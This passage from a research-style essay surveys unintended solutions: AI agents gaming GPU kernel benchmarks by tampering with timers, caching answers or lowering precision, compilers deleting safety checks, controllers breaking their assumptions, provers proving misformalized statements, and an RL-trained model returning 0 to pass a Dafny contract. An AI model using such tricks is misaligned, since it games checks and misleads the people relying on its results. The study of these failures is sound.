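*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which had AI agents optimize kernels over several rounds, found more exploitation. Automatic checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reason, in 259 cases, was calculating at lower precision than the problem called for and converting the result back. This exploits the tolerance for numerical differences, though the benchmark sometimes allows it when the result stays accurate enough. Most of the other rejected kernels interfered with the timer, hid work from it or returned stored answers. The 14.5% is a share of all submissions, so it is not comparable with the 0.9%, which covers only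 fast kernels that had already passed stricter tests.

Kernels can also compute the right answer in a way the evaluator did not want. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes solutions that called the existing library function and passed its output through a new kernel that only copied it. *KernelGenBench* (2026) reports a similar case in which the new kernel did no useful work. Comparing outputs cannot catch these cases because the outputs are correct, so the specification must also include the requirement to write a new kernel.

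The most extreme speedups are easy to spot. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some kernels appeared more than 1,000 times as fast because they stored their first answer and returned it when the benchmark repeated the same input. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing each result with the hardware's theoretical limit. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so any kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping work. A kernel that skips only a little work and finishes in a believable time would pass this check. The lab also warns that new exploits, often harder to detect, have appeared after it fixed the known ones.

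When agents build on their own earlier attempts, an early exploit can also make unintended solutions more likely in all later attempts. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) gave agents 40 attempts per problem and observed that once one attempt had gamed the evaluation, later attempts tended to reuse the trick. The small model leaves out this effect because its draws are independent.

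## What happens when compilers and controller synthesizers follow the rules exactly?

Weak tests explain many of the unintended solutions described so far, but compilers and controller synthesizers have to do more than pass tests. An optimizing compiler must preserve a program's meaning for every input, and a controller synthesizer must satisfy a logical formula in every possible run. Both can meet these requirements and still produce something nobody wanted, because the language standard or the formula permits it.

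### Undefined behavior in C

A compiler's specification consists of the source program and the language standard, which defines what each construct in the program means. The C standard deliberately leaves some behavior undefined. If a program divides by zero, reads through a null pointer (one that points to no object) or adds two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, the standard places no requirements on what the compiled program does.

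One reason for this freedom is that processors differ. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012) explain in *Undefined Behavior*, dividing by zero raises an error on x86 processors but not on PowerPC processors. If C required an error on every processor, compilers for PowerPC would have to add instructions to check for division by zero.

Compilers also use the gaps to make programs faster. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the rule for this. A compiler may replace a program P with another program P′ if, for every input, either both produce the same result without undefined behavior, or P has undefined behavior on that input. P′ may do anything on inputs where P has undefined behavior, so the compiler can pick whichever P′ runs fastest on the other inputs.

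### How a safety check disappears

A well-known example comes from a network driver in the Linux kernel. In simplified form, the code was:

```
1   sk = tun->sk;
2   if (tun == NULL)
3       return POLLERR;
4   /* continue, using tun */
```

Line 1 reads a field of the object that `tun` points to. Line 2 checks whether `tun` is null, and line 3 returns an error if so. The programmer made a mistake here, since the check should come before the read. The compiler gcc then processed the code roughly like this:

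1. Line 1 reads through `tun`, and reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior.
2. The compiler may therefore assume that `tun` is not null from this point on.
3. Under that assumption, the condition on line 2 is always false.
4. Lines 2 and 3 can never have any effect, so the compiler deletes them.

The program behaves the same with or without the check for any valid pointer, and for a null pointer the original already had undefined behavior at line 1. The deletion therefore follows the rule exactly, but it turned a mild bug into a security hole. A null pointer would normally crash the kernel at line 1. An attacker who had made memory address zero readable could get past line 1, but the check at line 2 would still have caught the null pointer. Without the check, the attacker could go on to gain higher privileges on the machine.

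Compilers remove overflow checks in a similar way. Signed integers on most processors wrap around when they get too large. In 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 100 gives −56. A Linux function for reserving disk space first rejected a negative `offset` and a `len` of zero or less. It then tested whether `offset + len` was negative, which would show that the sum had wrapped around. The earlier tests ensure that neither number is negative, and the compiler may assume that signed addition never overflows. It can therefore treat the sum as nonnegative and remove the test. The kernel's developers prevent this with a compiler setting.

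By the same reasoning, a compiler can remove a bug fix. Another part of the kernel divided by a number that a malicious disk image could make zero on some processors. A programmer added a check for zero, but the number came from a shift whose result can be zero only if the shift is too large, which is undefined. The compiler Clang therefore removed the check, and the code was still vulnerable.

Whether these are unintended solutions depends on whose intentions count. The programmers wanted their checks to run, and some blamed "GCC bugs" in their comments. The standard's writers gave compilers this freedom on purpose, and compiler developers argue that the programs are at fault. For people who rely on the compiled program, the missing check matters more than who was right.

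### Do newer compilers remove more checks?

Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues tested six such checks on 12 compilers, and every compiler removed at least one. They also compared older and newer versions of gcc and Clang. Both compilers have optimization levels from -O0 upwards, and developers usually release software compiled at -O2.

| Compiler | Released | Checks removed at -O1 or below | Checks removed at -O2 |
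|---|---|---|---|
| gcc 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| gcc 3.4.6 | 2006 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| gcc 4.2.1 | 2007 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| gcc 4.8.1 | 2013 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Clang 1.0 | 2009 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Clang 3.3 | 2013 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

At -O2, newer compiler versions removed more checks. This is partly because gcc 4 introduced an analysis that tracks the range of values each variable can have, and partly because compilers began using information about library functions, such as the one that returns an absolute value.

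The results for gcc 4.8.1 are the best evidence here that stronger optimization was responsible. Only the optimization level differs between the two columns, and the number of removed checks rises from none to five. The increase between versions is less uniform. For instance, gcc 4.2.1 kept the null-pointer check that gcc 3.4.6 had removed. The six examples came largely from known bugs and disputes, some about recent compilers, so they may exaggerate the trend.

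Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find out how much software was at risk. It simplifies a program twice, first without and then with the assumption that undefined behavior never occurs. Any code that disappears only the second time is "unstable", meaning that a compiler could legally remove it even though the programmer probably wanted it. STACK found unstable code in 3,471 (about 40%) of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contain C or C++. In the systems the researchers studied more closely, developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs.

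The 40% figure counts packages in which a sufficiently strong optimizer could remove something, whether or not existing compilers had broken them. For the database PostgreSQL, for example, STACK produced 68 reports. Nine led to prompt fixes after the researchers showed how to crash the database. Another 29 concerned checks that compilers from Intel or PathScale already removed, and four concerned harmless redundant code. The researchers called the other 26 "time bombs" because the code worked with every compiler they had tested, but a future compiler with a better optimizer could break it without any change to the program or the standard.

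PostgreSQL's developers replaced one unsafe overflow check with another. Dividing the smallest 64-bit integer, −2⁶³, by −1 gives 2⁶³, which is one too large to store. The original code checked for overflow after the division, when the program's behavior was already undefined. The researchers suggested checking for those two inputs before dividing. The developers instead wrote a check that negated the first number and looked at its sign, but negating −2⁶³ overflows too. The new check worked only because no production compiler had yet removed it.

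### Closing the gaps, and what it costs

Developers can tell a compiler not to exploit particular gaps in the specification. For example, the gcc flag `-fwrapv` makes signed addition wrap around, and `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` keeps checks like the one in the network driver. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, in 2012 the Linux kernel used all the flags they examined, while the developers of the Apache web server used none and corrected their code instead. Neither gcc nor Clang had a flag for division by zero, oversized shifts or uninitialized variables at the time. Lowering the optimization level is unreliable, because some compilers remove checks even at `-O0`.

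Another option is a sanitizer, which adds checks to the compiled program to detect undefined behavior as it runs. Most sanitizers slow programs down too much for everyday use, so developers mainly run them during testing. Compiler optimizations can also remove the added checks, and Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look UB*, built a tool to find optimizations that do this.

The most direct remedy is to change the standard to leave less behavior undefined. Proposals for C++ include giving local variables an initial value automatically and replacing some undefined behavior with "erroneous behavior". Compiler writers can also choose not to exploit everything the standard allows. For example, Clang could assume that a variable with a fixed list of named values never holds any other value, but by default it doesn't, because too many programs break that rule.

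The usual objection is that this would make programs slower. Popescu and Lopes tested that in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (2025). They identified 18 ways in which LLVM, which Clang is built on, exploits undefined behavior, and made it possible to switch each one off. They then compiled 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines of code and ran them on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

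The overall effect on speed was minimal. Popescu and Lopes investigated 12 of the larger changes, two of which were speedups. The largest slowdown was 13%, and it disappeared when the compiler optimized the whole program together instead of file by file. Only two slowdowns, of 3% and 4%, seemed impossible to fix with standard compiler techniques. The benchmarks don't cover every kind of program, and Wang, Chen and colleagues had earlier measured a slowdown of 7–9% in one program when they turned off three groups of optimizations. Still, most of the speed that modern compilers give programs evidently comes from other sources, so a standard with fewer gaps would slow programs only slightly.

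### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Reactive synthesis builds a controller, such as the software for a robot or a set of traffic lights, directly from a logical specification. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, which includes everything the controller does not control. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the controller chooses the outputs. The specification has the form

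assumptions about the environment ⇒ guarantees by the controller

A correct controller must meet its guarantees in every run where the environment satisfies the assumptions. Assumptions are usually unavoidable. For example, no controller can guarantee that a robot will keep patrolling two rooms if the door between them may stay locked forever.

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic can take impractically long, so many tools use a fragment called GR(1). It allows conditions on the starting state, safety conditions that hold at every step, and liveness conditions that must come true infinitely often. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, used GR(1) to specify a toy forklift that delivers cargo between stations. An ordinary laptop produced a controller with 3,412 states from seven assumptions and 12 guarantees in about two seconds.

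A specification with only two variables is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a robot looks after a door. The environment controls *open*, which is true when the door is open, and the robot controls *hold*, which is true when it is holding the door shut. The author writes two assumptions and one guarantee:

- Assumption 1: whenever *hold* is true, *open* is false at the next step.
- Assumption 2: *open* is true again and again, forever.
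- Guarantee: *open* is true while *hold* is false, again and again, forever.

The robot is meant to let people through. A controller that never holds the door does this, because people keep opening it. But a controller that always holds the door also satisfies the specification. The door stays shut from the second step onwards, so assumption 2 is false, and the robot no longer has to keep its guarantee. The formula is true because its first half is false, as in a vacuous theorem, but here the assumptions are consistent and the controller makes them fail.

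Real tools return controllers like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells shared by a robot and a moving obstacle. The robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, and the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the middle. The synthesizer slugs produced a controller that moves the robot into one of the obstacle's corners as soon as that corner is free and keeps it there forever, although the robot could wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. If the obstacle does not start moving, the robot parks in the middle passage. In both cases the robot stops the obstacle from completing its rounds. This breaks the assumption, so the controller satisfies the specification even though the robot never completes its own rounds.

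*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the version of GR(1) that slugs uses, a controller that breaks a liveness assumption must still meet its safety guarantees. The parked robot has stopped doing its job, but it still must not hit anything.

### Checking for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if the controller can never force the environment to break the assumptions. A tool can check this by replacing the guarantees with something impossible and running the synthesizer again. If the controller can still win from some state that the environment can reach, it must be forcing the environment to break an assumption. For the door, the new guarantee would be that "false" comes true again and again. The robot can still win by holding the door shut, so the specification is not well-separated.

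A small repair is to change Assumption 2 to "*open* or *hold* is true again and again". A robot that always holds the door then satisfies the assumption but breaks its own guarantee, so the synthesizer has to reject it. A robot that never holds the door works as before. The new version is also well-separated, since people can open the door one step after the robot lets go.

Adding more assumptions would not have helped, because the assumptions as a whole fail if the controller forces any one of them to fail. The repair worked because it weakened an assumption that the robot could break. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language and its tools, calls lack of well-separation a common problem. The tools can show how the controller forces a violation and highlight a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it. In the door example, that set contains both assumptions, because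 the robot can break the second only with the help of the first.

Beginners run into the problem too. *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 students through a semester in which they wrote 88 specifications for patrolling robots, vacuum cleaners and traffic lights. The paper lists poor separation and specifications that no controller can satisfy among the inherent obstacles to using the method. This judgment suggests that poor separation is widespread, but it is not a rate that can be compared with the figures for program repair.

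A well-separation check misses controllers that don't interfere with their assumptions but still behave in unintended ways because a guarantee is missing or too weak. Conner and colleagues therefore also inspect each controller after synthesis. They compared several ways of specifying how a robot should make progress after an action fails, using models that ranged from a coffee maker to a small drone. One formulation could produce controllers that met the specification but entered a loop from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their tool checks for such loops and does not generate executable code from a controller that has one.

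### Synthesizers that leave the environment a chance

Some researchers have changed the synthesizer instead of asking specification writers for better assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point in a run, the environment has some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. In the door example, the robot may hold the door for a while but must keep it possible for people to use it again and again. With this requirement, their algorithm produced the intended behavior in the maze.

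Majumdar and colleagues also prove that no extra assumption or guarantee in GR(1) could express the requirement. An ordinary condition is true or false of a single run, but this one concerns what could still have happened at each point in the run. Even an author who fully understood the loophole could not close it in general by adding assumptions or guarantees, so the algorithm itself has to change. The new algorithm is somewhat more complicated, but its running time grows at the same rate as the standard one's.

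Earlier methods for cooperative synthesis were designed to find a controller that makes the assumptions and guarantees true together, which rules out vacuous success. When that is impossible, they use weaker forms of cooperation. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when they could. Hardware engineers use a related safeguard, vacuity detection, which flags properties that hold for trivial reasons.

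### What more computing power changes

Greater strength affects compilers and exact synthesizers differently. A compiler never finds every legal simplification of a program, so each new analysis can exploit a gap that earlier versions did not. PostgreSQL's 26 time bombs were such gaps. STACK can find many of them in advance by analyzing code more aggressively than current compilers do, but it caught only seven of ten known examples in one test, and future compilers may use analyses that it lacks.

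A GR(1) synthesizer, by contrast, works out every position in the game from which the controller can win. If the robot can win by blocking the door, the synthesizer will establish this on a slow computer as well as a fast one, and a faster computer won't find any other ways to win. The well-separation check is also complete, so if it finds no way for the controller to force a violation, none exists in that specification.

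In the maze, a controller that cooperates and one that parks the robot could both win, and slugs happened to return the parking controller. Its diagram has five states and the cooperative one has ten, so a tool that favored small controllers would probably return the parking controller too. As with the scored searches in the small model, how a tool chooses among acceptable solutions can matter more than how much computation it uses.

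More computing power allows synthesizers to handle larger specifications, which tend to contain more assumptions that the controller might be able to break. The share of controllers that win by breaking an assumption could therefore rise as synthesizers get faster, even though the loopholes in any one specification stay the same.

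## Do stronger theorem provers prove the wrong theorem more often?

A theorem prover, like a controller synthesizer, has to meet its specification exactly, but it can still prove a statement that its user didn't intend. This matters more now that AI systems can prove so much. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proving service that runs on a freely downloadable language model and has proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult undergraduate competition.

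### From a question to a Lean statement

A question's meaning can change when a mathematician puts it into words or when someone translates those words into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, sorts misformalizations by where they arise. In a translation error, the text is clear and correct but the Lean differs from it. In an underspecified problem, the text omits a detail that experts would fill in. In a source error, the text itself misstates the question its author intended.

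One translation error in the collection concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the polynomial's degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial therefore met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. Another problem, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, was underspecified. It was implicitly about all sufficiently large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards, so a single small counterexample could have settled that version.

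Source errors are common in the problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician whose open questions Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 728 is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be larger than εn, and a + b must be larger than n + C log n. The original wording did not require ε to be small or set an upper limit on a + b. So for any ε below 1, setting a = b = n for a large enough n meets the conditions and makes the two products identical. The corrected version rules out this solution by also requiring a + b to be less than n + C′ log n.

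Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a result on Erdős problem 728 in Lean, working from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which no earlier solution has been found. It also notes that the problem's wording on the website was vague at the time and that Erdős's intention was unclear. Someone therefore had to choose an interpretation worth proving before the proof could mean much.

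### Which version of problem 124 did Aristotle prove?

Problem 124 concerns writing large numbers as sums of distinct powers. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean version from *Formal Conjectures*, and it found a short proof. People on social media shared the proof as the solution to a problem that had been open for about 30 years.

Lean users discussed Aristotle's proof in the Zulip Chat Archive thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that the Lean statement seemed to have a problem and needed checking. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had really asked, but that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one appears in a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors. Aristotle proved the easier one, which Erdős alone posed in two obscure problem collections in 1997.

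*Formal Conjectures* adds that the Lean statement originally contained an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis can make a theorem easier to prove, because the prover may use it. Aristotle's proof didn't use this one, so it also works for the statement without it.

These accounts are compatible because they describe different faults. The Lean statement was flawed, but the flaw didn't affect the result. The gap between the easy and hard versions was already in Erdős's publications, and a perfect translation of the 1997 text would have led to the same short proof. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 and written it down wrongly, but he called this pure speculation. He also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that it had been overlooked. We can't know whether Aristotle's proof was an unintended solution,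 but it evidently did not answer the 1996 question.

### Fifty correct answers that missed the point

Single cases like these don't show how often provers miss the intended question. The clearest count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026). In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia read the problems, wrote its answers and checked them with a built-in verifier, all in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier flagged 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded those answers, setting aside 12 as too ambiguous to mark right or wrong.

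| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) missed what Erdős had meant. Of the other 13, eight matched solutions already in the literature. The remaining five appeared to be new, though three solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would make a research paper by itself.

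Translation into Lean can't explain any of the 50, because Aletheia worked from informal statements. A few problems contained subtle mistakes from the website or from Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia lacked the definitions and conventions on Bloom's site, so it used the wrong one of two valid meanings for a technical term. Much of the 79% therefore comes from missing information, and an agent that had the conventions would probably have done better.

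The misread problems were often but not always trivial. Aletheia correctly solved a substantial version of problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told the team that the formulation in the paper was wrong.

In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Joseph Myers argued that formalizing the answers could separate the 137 flawed ones from the 63 correct ones, but would do little to show which of the 63 were interesting. A perfect checker that removed all the flawed answers and kept the rest would have left the same 50 that missed the intended problem, but raised their share from 25% to 79%. A high share of unintended answers can therefore result from removing ordinary errors.

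Kevin Barreto, who worked on the Aletheia study, wrote in the same discussion that he had pushed for automatic translation into Lean. The team rejected the idea because checking the translated statements would have taken too much effort. Another participant, Ralf Stephan, put much of the blame on Erdős's unstated assumptions.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the meaning of "density"

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave their system, AlphaProof Nexus, the problems in Lean from the start. A language model drafts a proof, checks it with Lean and revises it in response to the error messages. The most capable version of the system also runs many attempts in parallel, ranks them, and passes smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialized prover.

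When this system failed on a problem, its best attempts often relied on an unproved lemma that restated the target. Others relied on "known results" that did not exist. Lean accepts neither as a finished proof, so the main shortcut left is to exploit a flaw in the formal statement.

The system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. The count of nine is somewhat high because it includes two parts each of problems 12 and 741, and variants of two other problems. One of those variants did not come from Erdős.

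Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the system on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, which the Gemini model had translated into Lean. They report 44 proofs of conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproved. Both totals count only proofs that passed review, so we can't use them to work out what share of all the proofs were of unintended statements. The paper describes several misformalizations that the system exposed.

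One of them came from the word "density" in problem 741. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the fraction of numbers up to N in the set approaches as N grows. For some sets this fraction never settles, so they have no density in the strict sense, but they still have an upper density, roughly the highest level the fraction keeps returning to.

Erdős considered a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. He asked whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The system proved that the answer is no if "density" has its strict meaning. Bloom suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the system then proved that the answer is yes for upper density. Someone who trusted the first proof without checking the definition would have got the wrong answer to the question Erdős probably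 meant to ask.

A problem from Green's list, about whether two families of functions are the same, followed a similar course. The system solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green told the team he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended conjecture, which the team formalized and the system proved correct.

In both cases, the prover found an intended solution once people had corrected the statement. A strong prover can recover this way because it can find intended solutions, which GenProg rarely could.

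Tsoukalas and colleagues also compared provers of different strength on the nine Erdős problems. A much simpler agent with the same language model solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the versions with smaller models solved any. The stronger provers' additional solutions were all intended ones, but the comparison could hardly have shown otherwise because it used only problems whose statements experts had already approved.

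### When the prover writes its own statement

A prover that also translates the problem into Lean can get the translation wrong even when the original text is fine. The GitHub user igorrivin (2026) tested Aristotle on 823 problems from an analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. *From 67% to 97%* reports that Aristotle produced a complete proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formalizations had the right meaning. Between 31% and 34% of the problems with a complete proof must therefore have had an unfaithful formal statement.

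One problem was to prove that a balance with two pans can weigh any whole number in exactly one way, using weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the claim that there is only one. In two other examples in the post, Aristotle proved some supporting results but never stated the main theorem. These are less like proofs of a wrong theorem, because a reader looking for the main theorem would soon notice that it was missing.

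The test also covered general-purpose language models. GPT-5.4 gave faithful statements for 85.2% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 73.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 50.8%. Four other models scored between 16% and 33%. Aristotle, a specialized theorem prover, scored below two of the general models, so skill at finding proofs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will state the problem faithfully. Among the general models, the more capable ones often translated the problems more faithfully.

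These numbers call for some caution because the post is self-published, promotes its author's own pipeline, which scored 97.4%, and doesn't name the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 graded a smaller test in which it was also a contestant, described three days earlier in igorrivin (2026), in *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark*. It gave one of Gemini's statements only partial credit, even though the post calls that statement mathematically equivalent to the original problem.

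Scores in the smaller test were also much lower, including 38.3% for GPT-5.4, because missing outputs counted as failures. Of the 100 statements GPT-5.4 returned, 85 were correct, in line with the later result. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 85% versus 16%.

Different models can also make the same mistake. None of the seven models in the smaller test correctly formalized a problem about sequences that spread evenly over an interval. The most common error was to divide one whole number by another to calculate the fraction of terms in part of the interval. Lean discards the remainder, so the result could only be 0 or 1.

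### Landmark results with statements fixed in advance

Some of the most important proofs of 2026 avoided these problems. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. He also announced a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which allows calculus with complex numbers there and settled the Hopf problem of whether such a structure exists. *Formal Conjectures* already contained Lean versions of both questions, and formal proofs of those statements confirmed both results.

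Because the statement was fixed in advance, nobody could adjust it to suit a proof. It probably also helped that both results began as informal mathematics, so a mistake in the Lean statement could have hidden an error only if the informal argument happened to fail in a matching way. A search that works directly on a Lean statement has no informal argument to serve as a second check.

### A proof about the wrong Navier–Stokes problem?

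The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a million-dollar Millennium Prize for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. The official problem statement, by Charles Fefferman, lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one counts. Alternatives A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always moves smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Alternatives C and D say that motion can break down in these two settings, but here the solver may choose a smooth outside force.

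In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved C and D. OpenAI states the theorem for a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a limited region makes the fluid's maximum speed grow without bound as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays bounded. The accompanying Lean proof used the statement from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, such as different notation.

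On the day of the announcement, Scientific American reported that a second Millennium problem had been solved. Howlett was more doubtful in a later article for the magazine, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writing that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

The wording of the alternatives leaves a loophole. If an unforced fluid could break down in unlimited space, A would be false and C would be true, since the chosen force may be zero. But A and C could both be true, because a fluid might break down under a carefully designed force and always move smoothly without one. OpenAI's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an unforced fluid can break down.

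This is hard to classify as a misformalization. The Lean matches the official text, which openly allows a force. The official text is also carefully written in other respects. As Quanta Magazine explains, some earlier results on breakdown relied on a boundary around the fluid, which the prize problem rules out by using space that extends indefinitely. The proof appears to be an intended solution for the prize, but it does not resolve the unforced case, which some mathematicians mainly wanted to know about. Even a flawless comparison of the Lean with the official statement would not have revealed this difference between the prize problem and their question.

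### Do flawed statements fall first?

Flawed statements are often much easier to prove than the problems they were supposed to express. When they are, most of a weak prover's successes on a set of hard problems will be proofs of flawed statements, while a stronger prover will also prove many correctly stated ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 Lean statements, 50 of which have flaws that make them easy. The figures below are invented.

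| Prover | Flawed statements proved | Faithful statements proved | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Stronger | 45 | 180 | 20% |
| Very strong | 50 | 850 | 6% |

A larger budget lowers the share of solutions that are unintended, even though it raises their number, which can never exceed 50. In the small model, a larger budget raised the share, because most of the unintended solutions there were to hard tasks, while here most are to easy ones.

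Stronger search also does less damage in theorem proving than in program repair, because all proofs of the same Lean statement establish the same thing, while programs that pass the same tests can behave differently. Any flaw is therefore usually in the statement, and if the statement is faithful to the intended theorem, a stronger search has no unintended proofs to find.

Problems that ask the solver to supply an answer are an exception. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver might define its answer as "the smallest number with that property". Lean could accept this if such a number exists, although the reader learns nothing from it. *Formal Conjectures* therefore leaves it to mathematicians, or to capable AI systems, to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

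Some evidence suggests that provers prove flawed statements first. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements throughout *Formal Conjectures*, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. The share of misformalizations is evidently high at the edge of what the prover can do, but it is lower on easier material. An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them research problems that mathematicians had already solved and the rest more routine, found only three that were weaker than intended. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved about 22 of the 100 in a single attempt without tools, and Claude Opus 5 proved 68 with access to Lean. Even if each model had proved all three weakened statements, those three would have made up about 14% of Gemini's proofs and 4% of Claude's.

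The textbook test doesn't fit this explanation. Aristotle proved almost everything, so the flawed third can't simply have been the easy part of the collection. Aristotle wrote a new statement for each problem and could make a mistake in each one. When a prover writes its own statements, finding more proofs won't lower the flawed share unless the translations also improve. A prover that may rewrite a statement after failing to prove it could even drift towards easier theorems.

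The share could also stay high because people keep moving to harder problems. *Formal Conjectures* has 1,642 open conjectures and is still growing, and the easiest new entries to prove may again be the flawed ones. Stronger provers can also exploit flaws that a weaker one would miss, since proofs of misformalized statements are not always trivial. None of these studies ran weak and strong provers on the same set of deliberately flawed statements. The repository's past errors and their corrections would suit such a test, because each correction shows what the flawed Lean statement was meant to express.

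## What happens when a model is trained or run against a program verifier?

A model that writes verified programs can pick any program that a weak contract permits, whereas a prover works with a fixed Lean statement. The model's choice depends partly on its training, and developers now often train models against the verifier.

### Learning from the verifier

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each task, a model writes several programs, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring programs more likely. Nobody has to write example answers or judge the results, which helps a lot with languages like Dafny that have little verified code for a model to learn from.

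For an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs that pass the Dafny verifier. Tan used 618 programming exercises from the vericoding benchmark for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a prose description of the exercise, its Dafny contract and an empty program body, and the model wrote eight programs per prompt. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A program that changed the contract or switched off verification earned 0 even if it verified.

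The update depends on how each program compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight programs earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a pass/fail reward and a probability p that each program passes, the chance that some pass and others fail is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 15% when p is 0.02. A model that rarely solves the exercises therefore learns mainly from those with an easy way to pass, intended or not.

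The average validation reward was 0.022 before training, peaked at 0.581 after 430 steps, and ended at 0.539 after 500. Because programs that compile but don't verify earn partial credit, an average of 0.581 means between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. This appears to be a large improvement for a small model.

### Returning 0 and calling a helper

Tan then read the model's answers to the five validation prompts that the software had logged at each checkpoint. The contract for one exercise, Cowbell Packing, required only this of the answer:

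```
ensures result >= 0
```

The trained model's whole program was `result := 0;`. Dafny correctly verified it, as it did the zero-returning ladder program in Silva and colleagues' study. The trained model's prompt also described the real exercise in prose, but only the contract affected the reward.

Another exercise asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its file defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes a × b − a − b + 1, and the contract required the result to equal the helper's value. The model called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, because the model did not have to work out the formula. But the program returns the right answer for every valid input, so it is an intended solution for someone who needs the area of a farm. It is a problem only for someone who wants to teach or test programming. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this shortcut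 in their benchmark with "ghost" functions, which a contract can mention but a running program cannot call.

The thesis defines a hack rate, which would miss both cases. A program counts as a strict success if it verifies, leaves the contract unchanged and contains nothing that disables the verifier. The hack rate is then

P(not a strict success | the program verifies)

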